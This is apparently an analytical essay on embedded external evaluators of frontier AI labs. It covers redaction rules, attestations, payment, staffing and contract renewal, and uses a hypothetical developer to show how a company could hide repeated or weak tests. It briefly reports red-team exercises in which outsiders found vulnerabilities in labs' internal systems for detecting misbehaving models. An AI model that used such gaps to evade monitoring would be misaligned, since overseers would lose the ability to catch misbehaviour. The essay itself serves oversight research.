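Outsiders couldn't determine how many tests a developer had run, even by pooling what they knew. If Larkfield repeated its laboratory study four times and reported the best result, an evaluator with an employee's access could find the schedules, the payments to novices or a message complaining about the third attempt. Larkfield could no longer rely on the repetition going undetected. But an evaluator who received only the files for the reported study could still find them consistent with an honest test.

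Weak elicitation is harder to recognise, even for an evaluator inside the company. She could find out that two people worked on the prompts for a week, but she would need skill and experience to judge whether that was enough. She might also run her own elicitation, which METR can do within the OpenAI training run it is examining, and compare the scores.

An embedded evaluator could compare Larkfield's published report with its internal results and notice an omission. She might also see that Larkfield had released a model before its safeguards were ready, or had changed the threshold after seeing the score. But she couldn't stop the release. She could only publish her findings, so they would deter Larkfield only as far as the publication rules let her disclose them.

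### When a missing complaint is reassuring

Readers can't see what a redaction hides, but they can still learn something from the evaluator's right to object to it. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports that are all reassuring as published, but the developer has removed something from ten of them that would have changed a reader's mind. If evaluators must accept redactions without comment, a reader has to allow for a 10 percent chance that any given report is one of the ten.

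Now suppose that evaluators are allowed to object publicly and do so in eight of the ten cases. Of the 92 reports without an objection, only two hide something important, so the chance that an unchallenged report is misleading falls to about 2 percent. Readers don't learn the missing facts from the eight objections, but they do learn that somebody who knows those facts thinks they matter. As in unravelling, readers can then assume the worst, and Larkfield gains from a redaction only if the truth is worse than what they imagine.

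METR had done parts of this before it joined Anthropic. When it reviewed a pilot risk report in October 2025, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions and commented on Anthropic's redaction decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, goes further by stating that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers therefore don't have to interpret METR's silence about redactions, because METR would have had to publish a false statement to conceal an important one.

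Such a statement covers only what somebody removed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of another Anthropic risk report. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redaction in it. But the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR didn't review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. Larkfield could similarly avoid a redaction notice by never putting the awkward figure in the report.

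Transluce's agreement creates a different problem by banning all publication about internal-only models. The public will read nothing about such a model whether Transluce finds it honest or deceptive, so readers can't infer anything from the silence. The board committee will get the full findings and could act on them, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to do so.

The attestation rule lies in between. Suppose Larkfield's employees make 20 useful statements to an evaluator, two of which embarrass the company. If Larkfield confirms only the other 18, readers can guess why it refused to confirm those two. Larkfield would do better to refuse ten, because only two of the refusals would then conceal anything embarrassing. It could explain the other eight by saying that its lawyers were busy or that the statements contained trade secrets. The evaluator could make refusals more informative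 by publishing how many attestations she requested and received. Readers would then at least notice if a company refused half of them.

### Payment, staffing and renewal

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They proposed that, at a minimum, AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator shouldn't accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

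A fixed fee to Accenture would satisfy the condition on payment, but its other business with Anthropic, if significant, would break the letter's rules. According to Clubic, Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one client, but the people who run the evaluation may still care about keeping the contract. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment were paid from a shared fund.

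METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Banning payments doesn't remove such ties, but evaluators with different ties could check METR's conclusions.

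Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest.

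Even a well-funded evaluator may not have enough people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic, because companies rarely volunteer to give outsiders this kind of access.

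The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a small team can quickly have more material than it can analyze. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

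A small team can still detect repeated misconduct. If evaluators have time to check a random tenth of Larkfield's tests, they have a 10 percent chance of catching a single badly run test. If Larkfield ran ten tests badly, the chance of catching at least one is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This works only if Larkfield can't predict which tests they will check. If the agreement limits them to one training run, Larkfield can run tests badly on another, knowing the evaluators won't check them.

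Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Banks can't choose their examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige either company to keep them. An evaluator who takes no money may still want access for the next assessment, much as Gujarat's auditors wanted next year's contract.

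Ending an arrangement can also be revealing. If Larkfield expelled its evaluators halfway through their work, outsiders would ask what they had found. But if it let a six-week pilot expire, it could cite a busy schedule or a disagreement about scope. Short contracts give a developer an innocent explanation for dropping an evaluator it dislikes. Larkfield could give up that excuse by agreeing in advance to a long contract and to publishing its reasons if it ended the contract early.

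### The first reports

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the weeks after the October agreement. The first, published on October 20, covered the risk of models misbehaving in high-stakes settings, and the second, published on November 5, covered the automation of AI research. The first came out only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so its publication doesn't show how much the new access contributed.

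METR also published a report on OpenAI on October 22, before OpenAI announced its pilots. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving models and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, with similar success. Even one or two outsiders with limited access can therefore find weaknesses that a company has missed, at least when the company lets them attack the system directly.

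In early December, Apollo was still planning its public reports, but it had already used its right to describe the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had announced that it would study training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion, readers will know to ask how much of the training it could examine.
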